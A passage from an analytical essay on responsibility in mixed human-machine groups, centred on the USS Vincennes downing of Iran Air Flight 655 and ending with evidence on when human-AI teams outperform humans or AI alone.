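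Storrs-Fox also thinks that mixed groups can close some of the gaps that AI agents create. If an AI agent acts as a member of a group, its action is the group's action, and the group can answer for it. He therefore sees a reason to require, as far as possible, that AI agents act only as members of mixed groups. But by his own argument, the group must also include people who can influence what the AI agent does.

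Storrs-Fox has not yet published an account of exactly which roles people must fill. In July 2025 he gave a talk on whether a mixed group can be blameworthy at the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, and his website lists a full paper as under peer review. Another abstract posted with *AI Declaration* reaches a similar position through the more general argument that a group can't have a moral property, such as blameworthiness, that is entirely absent among its members. A mixed group can therefore have such a property only if members capable of having it are suitably spread across the relevant roles and remain connected to what the group does. Neither condition is precise enough yet to decide hard cases, such as a manager who could in theory inspect any of 10,000 automated decisions a day.

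Ordinary judgements of blame may not follow these distinctions. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports experiments on teams of one person and an AI system, such as a bank's lending team that wrongly rejects applicants from a protected group. When both team members shared responsibility for the harm, participants shifted it towards the person. The effect may extend even to people's judgements of themselves, though one might have expected them to use the machine as an excuse. These findings concern whom people blame and can't show who deserves it, but they suggest that the person in a mixed group may take the blame for a decision he or she had little power to change.

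## How the Vincennes came to misread an airliner

On 3 July 1988 the computers aboard USS Vincennes recorded an aircraft climbing along a civil air route with a civil identification signal. But the crew members using those computers reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, finished it within four weeks. His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar tracks and what many of the operators selected on their consoles, but not what the captain and the two officers beside him selected. Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that the ship did not record its internal voice circuits either. The investigators therefore depended on memory for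 what people said to one another.

### The room and its screens

Aegis is a US Navy system of radar, computers, displays and weapon controls, designed mainly to defend ships against air attack. It could follow several hundred aircraft and ships at once, but its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed in his review of the report that people still had to identify the type of aircraft.

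*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) describes the layout of the combat information centre, where the crew worked. Captain Will Rogers sat between the tactical action officer, on his right, who was busy with the ship's own battle, and his air adviser, on his left. Another part of the room, known as "air alley", held an air-warfare coordinator, an identification supervisor and a tactical information coordinator, who kept the others informed about the aircraft around the ship.

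The captain and his advisers faced four large screens that showed aircraft and ships as symbols on a flat map. An operator could attach a label to a symbol, but the screens could not show an aircraft's current altitude. To find the altitude, someone had to select the aircraft on an individual console and read a number from a small text display.

The crew also interrogated aircraft by radio. A transmitter on the aircraft answers, or "squawks", in one of several modes. A Mode II reply identified a military aircraft. Civil aircraft replied in Mode III, with a four-digit code, but military aircraft could use Mode III too, so a Mode III reply did not prove that an aircraft was harmless.

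### Seven minutes

At 10:13 the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats, some of which had shot at the Vincennes's helicopter. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with civil airlines. Its route led towards the Vincennes. An operator classified the airliner as "unknown, assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast.

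The table combines the recorded positions with the investigators' reconstruction of events, for which they had to estimate some of the times.

| Time | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Events on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects the aircraft |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew sends the first radio warning |
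| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II signal and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The air adviser tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 20 miles; an officer suggests a civil aircraft |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | The information coordinator begins calling out updates, and reports of a descent follow |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | The ship launches two missiles |

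The missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet, and killed all 290 people aboard. Rogers had decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. During that time, a round jammed in one of the ship's two guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

The crew sent warnings on both the military and the civil distress frequencies, but the aircraft never answered. The investigators thought its pilots were probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to monitor the civil frequency. A pilot who heard the warnings might not have known which aircraft they were for. The crew addressed them to an "unknown aircraft", giving its course, speed and position, or to an "Iranian F-14". None of the Vincennes warnings quoted in the report mentions the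 airliner's four-digit code.

### A military signal from somewhere else

The identification supervisor saw the Mode II reply on a separate device for interrogating aircraft. The crew associated the reply's code, 1100, with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over the voice circuit, and another operator put the label "F-14" on the large screen. Throughout the flight, the main computer system held only the airliner's real signal, Mode III with the code 6760.

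Fogarty's team traced the false reading to the way the device worked. It accepted replies only from a chosen range, or "gate", which the operator had to move by hand. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship while the gate stayed near the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. Its reply would then have appeared to the supervisor to come from the airliner.

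This explanation fits the device's settings and the weather, but nobody identified the aircraft that replied. The idea of an F-14 may also have come before the signal. Two crew members remembered hearing of F-14s at 10:17, and a third remembered a possible F-4, another fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. If those memories are accurate, the reading at 10:20 confirmed what people already expected.

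Crowe argued that the label made little difference, because the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft the same way. But Rogers listed the Mode II signal among his reasons for firing, so it evidently had some influence on his decision.

### The timetable, the air route and a spoken doubt

The airline timetable could have corrected the mistake. US Department of Defense investigators found that the identification supervisor looked at it when the aircraft first appeared. Iran Air Flight 655 was due to leave at 9:50 but took off 27 minutes late, and according to Dotterway, the supervisor ruled it out because of the delay. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, puts the delay at 18 minutes and thinks the supervisor missed the entry. The timetable showed only when flights were due to leave, and he had to compare it with the radar himself while the ship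 was in a gun battle.

The display of the air route also misled the captain. The route was 20 miles wide, and the airliner was well inside it, between three and four miles from the centre, but one of the large screens showed the route as a single line. Rogers had seen airliners keep to the centre and considered this one's position suspicious. It would have looked ordinary if the screen had shown the route's full width.

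At 10:21 an officer saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, to the captain and the air adviser. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, but the label on the screen still read "F-14". On the Palau, the recorder wrote down each bearing before it could be lost, whereas the Vincennes crew had recorded the mistaken identification but not the doubt about it. A minute later they were still addressing the aircraft as an Iranian fighter.

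### How a climb became a descent

The crew had the correct altitudes and included them in the radio warnings. The figures rose from 4,000 feet at 10:19 to 7,000 at 10:21, then to 9,000 and 10,000 at 10:22. But the people reading them out were speaking to the aircraft, and someone had to compare successive warnings to notice the climb.

According to Crowe, the captain also received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The information coordinator then began reporting that it was descending, 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. The air adviser passed this on without checking it. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region and reviewed the report before Crowe, wrote that a quick look at the adviser's own console would have shown the altitude increasing, but the adviser would have needed two readings to see the climb. The aircraft was gaining about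 1,700 feet per minute, or only about 140 feet in five seconds, so a single look would have shown only that it was high.

A Navy medical team that Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the information coordinator, convinced that an F-14 was attacking, unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Five psychologists who later testified to Congress likewise blamed predictable failures of judgement under stress. But the medical team also wrote in its report, in a passage that Rogers published in his memoir and Roberts quotes, that it was "highly implausible" that five or more people would misperceive their displays in the same way.

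That objection is strong only if the five formed their beliefs separately. Crowe noted that three others had supported the information coordinator's belief, but that it was not clear whether they had reached it independently. The coordinator was repeating his reports on a shared circuit, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. As in Hutchins's simulations, people who agree after hearing one another provide weaker evidence than the same number who agree independently.

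Fogarty's team also suggested a simpler explanation, that the information coordinator may have confused range with altitude, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. His testimony fits this well. He remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Crist describes his reports as giving a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is how a falling range would sound to someone who took miles for thousands of feet. These details don't prove that he confused the two, but such a mistake would explain the reports of a steady descent without anyone having made up numbers.

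Several witnesses remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet. The investigators found that it was at that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell toward the sea. At least one witness apparently remembered this reading as coming earlier than it did, and the others may have done the same or picked up the figure from colleagues.

The mistaken account then spread beyond the ship. The Vincennes's written report that day described the aircraft as descending, at an altitude of 7,800 feet, and transmitting a Mode II signal. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public statement, in which he said the aircraft had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and was outside its air corridor.

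The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have settled the issue, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered.

### The track number that changed

Rogers later offered another explanation, which Dotterway developed from interviews with him. Aegis had given the airliner the track number 4474. USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, entered the same aircraft as 4131 in the data link between the ships. The Aegis computers matched the two numbers to one aircraft, switched to 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting anyone.

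According to Rogers, another American warship then gave the number 4474 to an A-6, a US Navy attack aircraft descending far to the south-east. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and so read out the A-6's speed and altitude.

The official timeline confirms part of this. At 10:22 one console displayed track 4474 for five seconds, showing an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The speed hints at a mix-up, because the identification supervisor later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 380.

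Fogarty's team rejected the idea that tracks had been mixed up, reasoning that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This does not rule out Rogers's explanation, which depends on the reuse of a different number, 4474. Roberts reports that the investigators were told about the problem but apparently did not include it in their findings.

Dotterway's statistical argument adds little. She plotted altitude against range and found that the correlation was weak (−0.293) with the reading for 4474 and almost perfect (−0.997) without it. This shows that the reading came from a second aircraft, which was already clear from its distance. It does not show that anyone mistook one aircraft for the other, and she concedes that it is unclear whether the operator passed the reading on.

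The timing and the testimony also count against Rogers's explanation. The console displayed the A-6 more than a minute before the time Crowe gives for the first wrong altitude reports to the captain, though one operator remembered reporting a descent earlier, on a different circuit. More seriously, the information coordinator, who was the main source of those reports, remembered that the airliner's number had changed to 4131 while it was still more than 30 miles away. There is good evidence that the number was reused, but the evidence that this misled the captain is largely his own later recollection.

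### What the crew of the Sides concluded

The Sides, which had less advanced equipment than the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft. Its commander judged that the aircraft was not a threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Rochlin concludes that "in precisely the same circumstances" the advanced system failed to identify the aircraft correctly and the simpler one succeeded.

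Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was going to pass it rather than fly straight towards it. According to the US Department of Defense, the commander's reasons for not treating the aircraft as a threat included this course, the lack of radar signals from the aircraft, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The last reason would have applied even if the aircraft was a fighter, so he may have judged it harmless without concluding that it was an airliner. The comparison shows that a calmer reading of the same aircraft was possible, but it is weak evidence about whether simpler technology is safer.

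Other people on the Sides did identify the aircraft as an airliner. Two of them remembered telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Dotterway repeats Rogers's claim that an operator trying to get the officer's attention was told to "Shut up". Nobody passed the identification to the Vincennes, so Rogers did not have it, even though the Sides was by then under his tactical command.

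### More than an operator's mistake

When the first findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data and given their captain false information. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain why nobody corrected them. Seifert and Hutchins found that to catch a mistake on a ship's bridge, someone must be able to perceive it, know enough to recognise it and be paying attention. Each condition was hard to meet on the Vincennes:

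- The altitude was on individual consoles, not on the screens that the senior officers shared. The captain's display was set to the gunboats, and he normally relied on others to read the consoles.
- On the way to the Persian Gulf, Rogers had moved the coordination of air defence from air alley to the adviser beside him. The coordinator in air alley was inexperienced and had become largely a console operator. Crist thought that this removed a second check on the reports.
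- The adviser was also the ship's radio link to headquarters, which left him less time to check the reports himself.
- So many people were using the main voice circuit that it was hard to get information across, and the crew had to switch between two circuits.
- Headquarters approved the plan to fire on condition that the ship first warned the aircraft, but it had no usable live data link and could not check the identification.

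A distributed account thus explains how one wrong reading could reach the captain unchecked, and it suggests changing the displays. Better selection and training might produce a more careful information coordinator, but would not put the altitude where his captain could see it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced both display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

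Such an account can fit almost any accident once the result is known. Rochlin complains that stress was present on the Vincennes but "in no way explanatory", and the same might be said of a crowded voice circuit. Crews work with awkward displays and poor communications on many days when nothing goes wrong. Dotterway reports that in an exercise in May 1988, the Vincennes crew effectively picked out attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic. The missing altitude display cannot have caused the disaster by itself.

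Parts of the distributed account can be tested. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the interrogation gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested displaying the words "ascending" or "descending". Researchers could put crews in a simulator, some with these changes and some with the original equipment, and have them face an airliner during a gun battle. They could also vary whether operators reported an altitude before or after hearing a colleague's. If the changes did not affect how often crews misjudged the aircraft, that would count against the account. The trial could not show whether Rogers would have held his fire if he had known that the aircraft was climbing.

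## Who was blamed for the Vincennes shootdown, and on what grounds

The US Navy punished nobody for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655. Rear Admiral Fogarty concluded that no one in the Navy had been negligent or culpable, and he recommended no disciplinary or administrative action. His report, which the US Department of Defense published with his superiors' comments, also cleared the Aegis system, which had "functioned as designed". He wrote that stress, fixation on one task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role".

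### How the Navy cleared its officers

Fogarty and Admiral Crowe judged each officer by what he believed at the time. Captain Rogers had heard from an adviser he trusted that a fighter was descending towards his ship, so Crowe thought Rogers had "no other prudent or responsible course" than to fire. They excused the adviser in turn because he had trusted the information coordinator, who had misread his data under stress. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

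General Crist faulted the adviser in this chain and issued him a letter of censure for failing to make sure that what he told the captain was accurate. Such a letter is meant to teach and stays out of the officer's record. Crowe recommended withdrawing it because he did not think the adviser was culpable and because publicity had made it impossible to keep the letter private. Defense Secretary Carlucci ordered its withdrawal on 19 August 1988.

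The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* identifies the adviser as Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig. It wrongly attributes the proposal for the letter to Fogarty's panel, but Fogarty had recommended no action against anyone. Rochlin, citing the Washington Post, notes that Rogers and Lustig later received medals whose citations did not mention the airliner.

### The case against Iran

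Fogarty wrote that Iran had to share the responsibility. Crowe gave Iran the principal responsibility, because its gunboats had started the battle and it had let an airliner take off into it. He also called the aircrew's failure to monitor the distress frequency and answer the warnings negligent. While Fogarty's team was still investigating, Vice President George Bush insisted that the United States was not at fault, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End*.

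Crowe thought the airliner's crew probably knew nothing of the battle. When a reporter asked Carlucci whether the airport's controllers had known, he replied that it was not America's job to make the Iranian military talk to them. He and Crowe thus treated Iran as one agent and held what its gunboat crews knew against the whole country. If they had judged the Vincennes the same way, they would have had to say the ship knew the aircraft was climbing, because its computers and several of its crew had the right altitudes. A state may well have a duty to keep airliners away from its battles, but a consistent standard would not have cleared the ship so easily.

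Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, but the two governments settled before the Court ruled on who was responsible. EBSCO's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iranian Civilian Plane* dates the compensation to 1996, and The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655* gives the sum for the families of the Iranian victims as $61.8 million. The United States paid it *ex gratia*, meaning voluntarily and without accepting a legal duty to pay, and it neither admitted liability nor formally apologised. The Reagan administration had favoured compensation on much the same terms in 1988, as an act of compassion, though some members of Congress threatened to block it.

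### Failings that someone could have predicted

On 6 October 1988 five psychologists, representing the American Psychological Association, testified before the House Armed Services Committee. Roberts reports that they based their conclusions on Fogarty's report and the reviews of it. They emphasized stress, which Roberts finds surprising because the Navy's medical team, after three days with the crew, had judged them psychologically ready for further operations and recommended no change in crew or procedures. Neither the psychologists nor the medical team had observed the crew during the seven minutes leading up to the shootdown.

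The psychologists described the crew's failings as predictable, which partly excuses the crew, since it is hard to blame people for failing as most others would. It also gives grounds for blaming anyone who could have predicted the failure and designed or trained against it. The psychologists told the committee that the Office of Naval Research and other agencies had supported too little research on decisions under stress, though their own profession stood to benefit from more support. They also rejected "operator error" as a sufficient explanation of such disasters. Rochlin complains that neither the committee nor the Navy pursued this point.

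The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, had already criticised the Navy's tests of Aegis for lacking the kind of stress that might have prepared operators for combat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*. The Navy had given the danger some attention, since the crew's drills had included a hostile aircraft among commercial flights.

### Why was the captain's information so wrong?

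By Navy tradition, the commanding officer alone is responsible for everything that happens on his ship. Rochlin thinks this led the investigators to ask whether Rogers was justified in firing, given what he had been told, when they should have asked how the situation had become so bad and why his information was so wrong. Rochlin grants that they looked into these questions, but thinks they didn't look deeply enough. Once they had cleared both the officers and the equipment, they could attribute the deaths only to the misfortunes of war.

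Rochlin's own answer starts from the political scientist Martin Landau's distinction between managing a situation and trying to control it. People who manage a situation accept that they are uncertain and correct their picture of it as they go, like a fielder running back under a high ball. People who try to control it rely on a model that is supposed to cover everything that might happen. Rochlin argues that the Vincennes crew had trained for control and so reacted according to a script. On the aircraft carriers he had observed, the tactical action officer combined information from many sources into one picture. He thinks that on the Vincennes this officer had become just another source for the captain, who decided whether to activate the weapons. The contrast is suggestive, but he watched the carriers during exercises and knew the Vincennes only from documents.

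Rochlin also denies that stress excuses what happened, since a warship that works only in calm conditions has failed as a weapon. That standard is fair for a ship but harsh for a sailor who had no part in designing it. Rochlin's question about the information is compatible with the Navy's question about the captain, because an investigator can find out why a report was wrong and still ask whether the man who passed it on should have checked it.

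### The choices that came before

Other critics hold Rogers responsible for getting into the battle at all. Roberts reports that in Newsweek in July 1992, the journalist John Barry and Roger Charles, a retired Marine officer, accused the Navy of covering up for "an overeager captain". They relied on the disclosure that the Vincennes had been in Iranian territorial waters, and on interviews with Navy officers and sailors, some of whom called the ship a "Robo-cruiser" looking for trouble. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* confirms that the ship was inside Iranian waters and adds that the admiral who gave Rogers permission to fire on the gunboats did not know this.

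Crowe and these critics both trace the deaths to whoever brought about the battle. If Rogers went looking for a fight, Crowe's main ground for blaming Iran is much weaker. The record does not clearly support either side, since the gunboats fired at the ship's helicopter before Rogers closed in on them.

To blame Rogers on these grounds, the critics have to show that the attack on the helicopter didn't justify the pursuit, and that he could have foreseen the danger to airliners. The second point is easier to show, because eighteen air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters and more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week. If the critics are right on both points, Rogers would be to blame for creating an emergency in which a mistake was likely, but they would need a further argument to blame him for the mistake itself.

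### Was the captain in a Chinese Room?

In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, the Australian defence researcher Hew (2017) asks whether a command system can leave a commander unfit for praise or blame. He starts from a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room. Cards with Chinese symbols arrive through a slot, and an English rulebook tells him which cards to send out in return. If the rulebook is good enough, the people outside receive sensible answers in Chinese, although the man understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand anything. Some critics reply that the room as a whole understands Chinese, but Hew accepts Searle's conclusion for the sake of his argument.

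Hew then puts a commander in the room. The cards become symbols on a tactical display, and the rulebook becomes a drill such as "if this symbol enters that circle, set the flag to true". From this he derives two conditions that commanders must meet to be moral agents:

- They must deal with what the symbols mean, and not just follow rules about their shapes and positions.
- They must be able to check that the symbols are true, which includes checking that the sensors work and that the crew is using them properly.

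Hew compares these conditions with Aristotle's view that we pardon what people do under compulsion or through ignorance, unless the ignorance is their own fault. If a commander fails either condition, his responsibility might pass to the people who designed or approved the system, but Hew knows of no established way to divide it among them.

Hew at first suspected that the Vincennes's combat information centre had made its crew work like the man with the rulebook. He found this almost impossible to diagnose, because it requires knowing what other people are thinking. He settled on the narrower claim that meaning was lost as people and machines passed information to one another. For example, the crew attached a military code to the airliner's symbol, although the code probably came from another aircraft in a different place. His other example is the reused track number, which illustrates the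 idea well even if it did not mislead the captain.

Rogers was not much like the man in the room, who has no beliefs about what his cards mean. Rogers knew that the symbol stood for an aircraft, but he had a false belief about that aircraft. He held his fire at 20 miles partly because his crew had detected no signals from a fighter's radar.

Hew's second condition fits the case better, but whether it applies depends on the piece of information. The crew could have checked the altitude on their consoles. It would have been harder to discover that the military code came from somewhere else, especially in less than four minutes. But being unable to check a symbol doesn't stop someone from being a moral agent. A nurse who gives a fatal injection from a wrongly labelled bottle is still a moral agent, but she has an excuse. Hew claims only to have identified a hazard, and his advice to give commanders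 a way to check their sensors is sensible even if they would be moral agents without one.

### Applying the theories of agency

Hanson holds that a doer includes everything an action needs, so on his view Captain Rogers, the crew, Aegis and the missiles shot down the airliner together. He would have to reject Fogarty's separate verdicts on the crew and the equipment, and he would be right to, because every part can perform acceptably while the whole does something terrible. But the shootdown also needed the airliner, so Hanson again has trouble saying where the doer ends. A joint penalty in his sense might be to remove Rogers from Aegis ships, though only Rogers would feel it.

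Giere could treat the whole combat information centre as one cognitive system and still look for fault only in people. Those people could include some who were not aboard, such as whoever decided to leave altitude off the large screens and whoever designed an interrogation gate that operators had to move by hand. The formal parties to Fogarty's inquiry were the tactical action officer, the air adviser, Rogers and the admiral in charge of the task force, none of whom was there to answer for the design. Under Giere's approach, there might also be no one to blame if everyone involved had made a reasonable decision.

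If a group agent carried out the shootdown, it could be the ship's company or the Navy. Rogers practised "command by negation", in which subordinates act on their own unless the captain objects, so the crew did not simply carry out his orders. But he decided to fire and turned the key himself, so it is doubtful that the ship's company was an agent distinct from him.

The Navy is a better candidate for blame, because it can learn from incidents and change its procedures. On 8 June 1988 another American warship, USS Halyburton, repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and almost hit another airliner. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested, and the American embassy apologised. The task force first sent its ships an airline timetable on 28 June, five days before the shootdown, and Fogarty found that the ships still had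 too little information about civil routes and identification codes. This is evidence that the Navy knew its ships were a danger to airliners and could have done more, though the pilot at Dubai was in danger because he obeyed a warning, not because a ship mistook him for an attacker.

The Navy also controlled its rules of engagement. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Rules that make captains quicker to fire at a real attacker also make them quicker to fire at an airliner, so whoever writes the rules chooses between risking a ship and risking an airliner. Fogarty recommended leaving the rules unchanged.

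| View | Main thing to investigate | Main thing to repair | Whom to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogarty and Crowe | Whether officers acted reasonably on what they knew | Displays, training and the watch organisation | Nobody in the Navy |
| Critics of the captain | Why the ship was in Iranian waters | Limits on where captains may seek a fight | Rogers |
| Rochlin | Why the information was wrong | Reliance on systems built for control | Left open |
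| Hew | Whether commanders could understand and check the symbols | Ways to check the sensors | Left open |
| Hanson | The people and equipment together | Any part, or the way the parts combine | The combination |
| Giere | Everyone whose decisions mattered, including designers | Whatever those people got wrong | Individuals at fault, if any |
| Group agent | What the Navy knew and could have changed | How the Navy learns from incidents | The Navy, and any members at fault |

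People who agree on how the system failed, including how the wrong altitude reached Captain Rogers, can still disagree about whether he or his air adviser deserved blame. The adviser's several jobs help explain why he did not check the altitude on his own console, but he may still have been able to. Crowe wrote that nobody can double-check every report in battle, but also that the adviser should confirm important ones, such as a report of a descent. Whether the adviser deserved blame depends on how much one can fairly demand of an officer with 20 to 30 seconds to act. Rogers may also deserve blame for giving him so many jobs, depending on what Rogers could have foreseen.

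## Whether people and machines together do better than either alone

Rear Admiral Fogarty thought that Captain Rogers might not have fired on the airliner if he had relied on Aegis alone. Its computers had the right altitude, but the people who passed it on got it wrong. Yet people are usually paired with machines so that each will catch the other's mistakes. Whether they do depends on what happens when they disagree.

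### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a person and a machine judge the same yes-or-no cases, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and the person has the final say. Let *b* be the share of cases that both get right, *m* the share that only the machine gets right, and *h* the share that only the person gets right. In the remaining cases both are wrong, and because there are only two possible answers, they agree and nobody notices. When they disagree, the person sides with the machine with probability *a* if the machine is right and probability *c* if it is wrong. The accuracy of the pair is then:

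accuracy = *b* + *ma* + *h*(1 − *c*)

Suppose the person alone is right 80 per cent of the time, the machine alone is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Then both are right in 72 per cent of cases, only the machine is right in 18 per cent, and only the person is right in 8 per cent. If the person sides with the machine in 80 per cent of the cases where only the machine is right, and in 40 per cent of the cases where only the person is right, the pair is right in 72 + 14.4 + 4.8 = 91.2 per cent of all cases, which is better than either alone. But if the person sides with the machine 80 per cent of the time in both kinds of case, the pair is right in only 88 per cent of all cases, which is worse than the machine alone.

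When *a* and *c* are equal, the pair's accuracy falls between the person's and the machine's. More trust moves it towards the machine's 90 per cent, but never above that, and less trust moves it towards the person's 80. The pair can beat the machine only if the person can tell when to overrule it well enough to correct more cases than he or she spoils, so *h*(1 − *c*) must be greater than *m*(1 − *a*). With *a* at 0.8, *c* must be below 0.55.

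It is optimistic to assume that errors are independent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and machines may rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions. Suppose the two are as accurate as before but are both wrong in 8 per cent of cases instead of 2. Then *b* is 0.78, *m* is 0.12 and *h* is 0.02. With the same judgement, the person who brought the first pair to 91.2 per cent would bring this one to 88.8. Perfect judgement about disagreements would bring it only to 92.

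Woods worried about this kind of pairing in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), when expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a problem, were new. The paper described a typical design in which the machine decides what data it needs, the user collects them, and the machine offers a solution for the user to accept or reject. The user becomes a filter for bad solutions. Woods noted that researchers could describe this filter by two quantities: how well the user distinguishes good solutions from bad ones, and how much evidence the user demands before accepting one. In the formula, the gap between *a* and *c* reflects the first quantity, and a user who demands less evidence has higher values of both *a* and *c*.

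He also saw a problem for users who are responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject the machine's advice. Some will always find a reason to reject it, and others will never dare to overrule it. Very little was known at the time about how well people filter another decision-maker's solutions. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) took up the subject in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, an early study of technicians using an expert system.

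### Two large analyses of experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers and gave 370 comparisons. The three researchers call it human augmentation when the combination beats the person alone, and human-AI synergy when it beats both the person and the AI. The pair that reached 88 per cent is an example of augmentation without synergy.

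Hedges' *g* measures each difference as roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a gap of five points. On average, people and machines together beat people alone by 0.64, but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The advantage over people alone may be inflated, because tests suggested that journals had favoured studies that found one. The same tests showed no such bias in the comparison with the better of the two.

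The results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were more accurate on their own. The combination beat both by 0.46 when the people were more accurate, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was. Part of this pattern arises because a person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, after seeing the AI's output. A person who always ignored that output would match the better of the two if the person was more accurate, and fall short if the AI was.

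But ignoring the AI can't produce a gain. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. They point to an experiment that tested different tasks with the same design and an equally accurate AI. In judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI alone was right about 73 per cent of the time, people alone about 55 per cent, and the two together about 69 per cent. With images of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the combination 90.

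If we treat both tasks as yes-or-no and the errors as independent, the formula gives a rough estimate of how often participants were right when they and the AI disagreed. On the hotel reviews, they settled about 60 per cent of these disagreements correctly, but would have settled 69 per cent correctly by always following the AI. On the birds, they settled about 86 per cent correctly, compared with 61 per cent if they had always trusted themselves.

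The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, as they did in about 85 per cent of the comparisons. Combinations did better by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, but this could have been chance because there were only 34 such comparisons. Neither explanations of the AI's answers nor confidence ratings for them made a significant difference.

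*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, a hint that the shortfall was disappearing. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found it again in studies of generative AI. Their 420 papers barely overlap with the earlier set. In 1,955 comparisons with people working alone, the combinations of people and AI did better by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the combinations fell short of the better of the two by 0.35.

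Fewer than one comparison in ten therefore tests for synergy, and experiments that measure the AI alone may differ from the rest. The standard is also slightly too strict, because researchers use the same scores to decide whether people or the AI did better alone and to set the baseline. When the two scores are close, the higher one is probably partly due to luck. This matters less where the AI was far ahead. Because the analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers, it will also tend to lag behind the newest systems.

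### Trials in medicine

Clinical trials suggest that access to a good system is not enough to improve performance. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that each physician had an hour for up to six cases.

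Goh and colleagues proposed several explanations, including poor prompts, attachment to a first diagnosis and rejection of correct suggestions, but did not test them. A later analysis, *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, sorted physicians' chat logs from two randomised trials by how much of each case the physician had given the chatbot. Some physicians pasted in the whole case and others typed short queries, but neither approach was associated with higher scores. This makes it less likely that prompts with too little case information explain Goh and colleagues' result.

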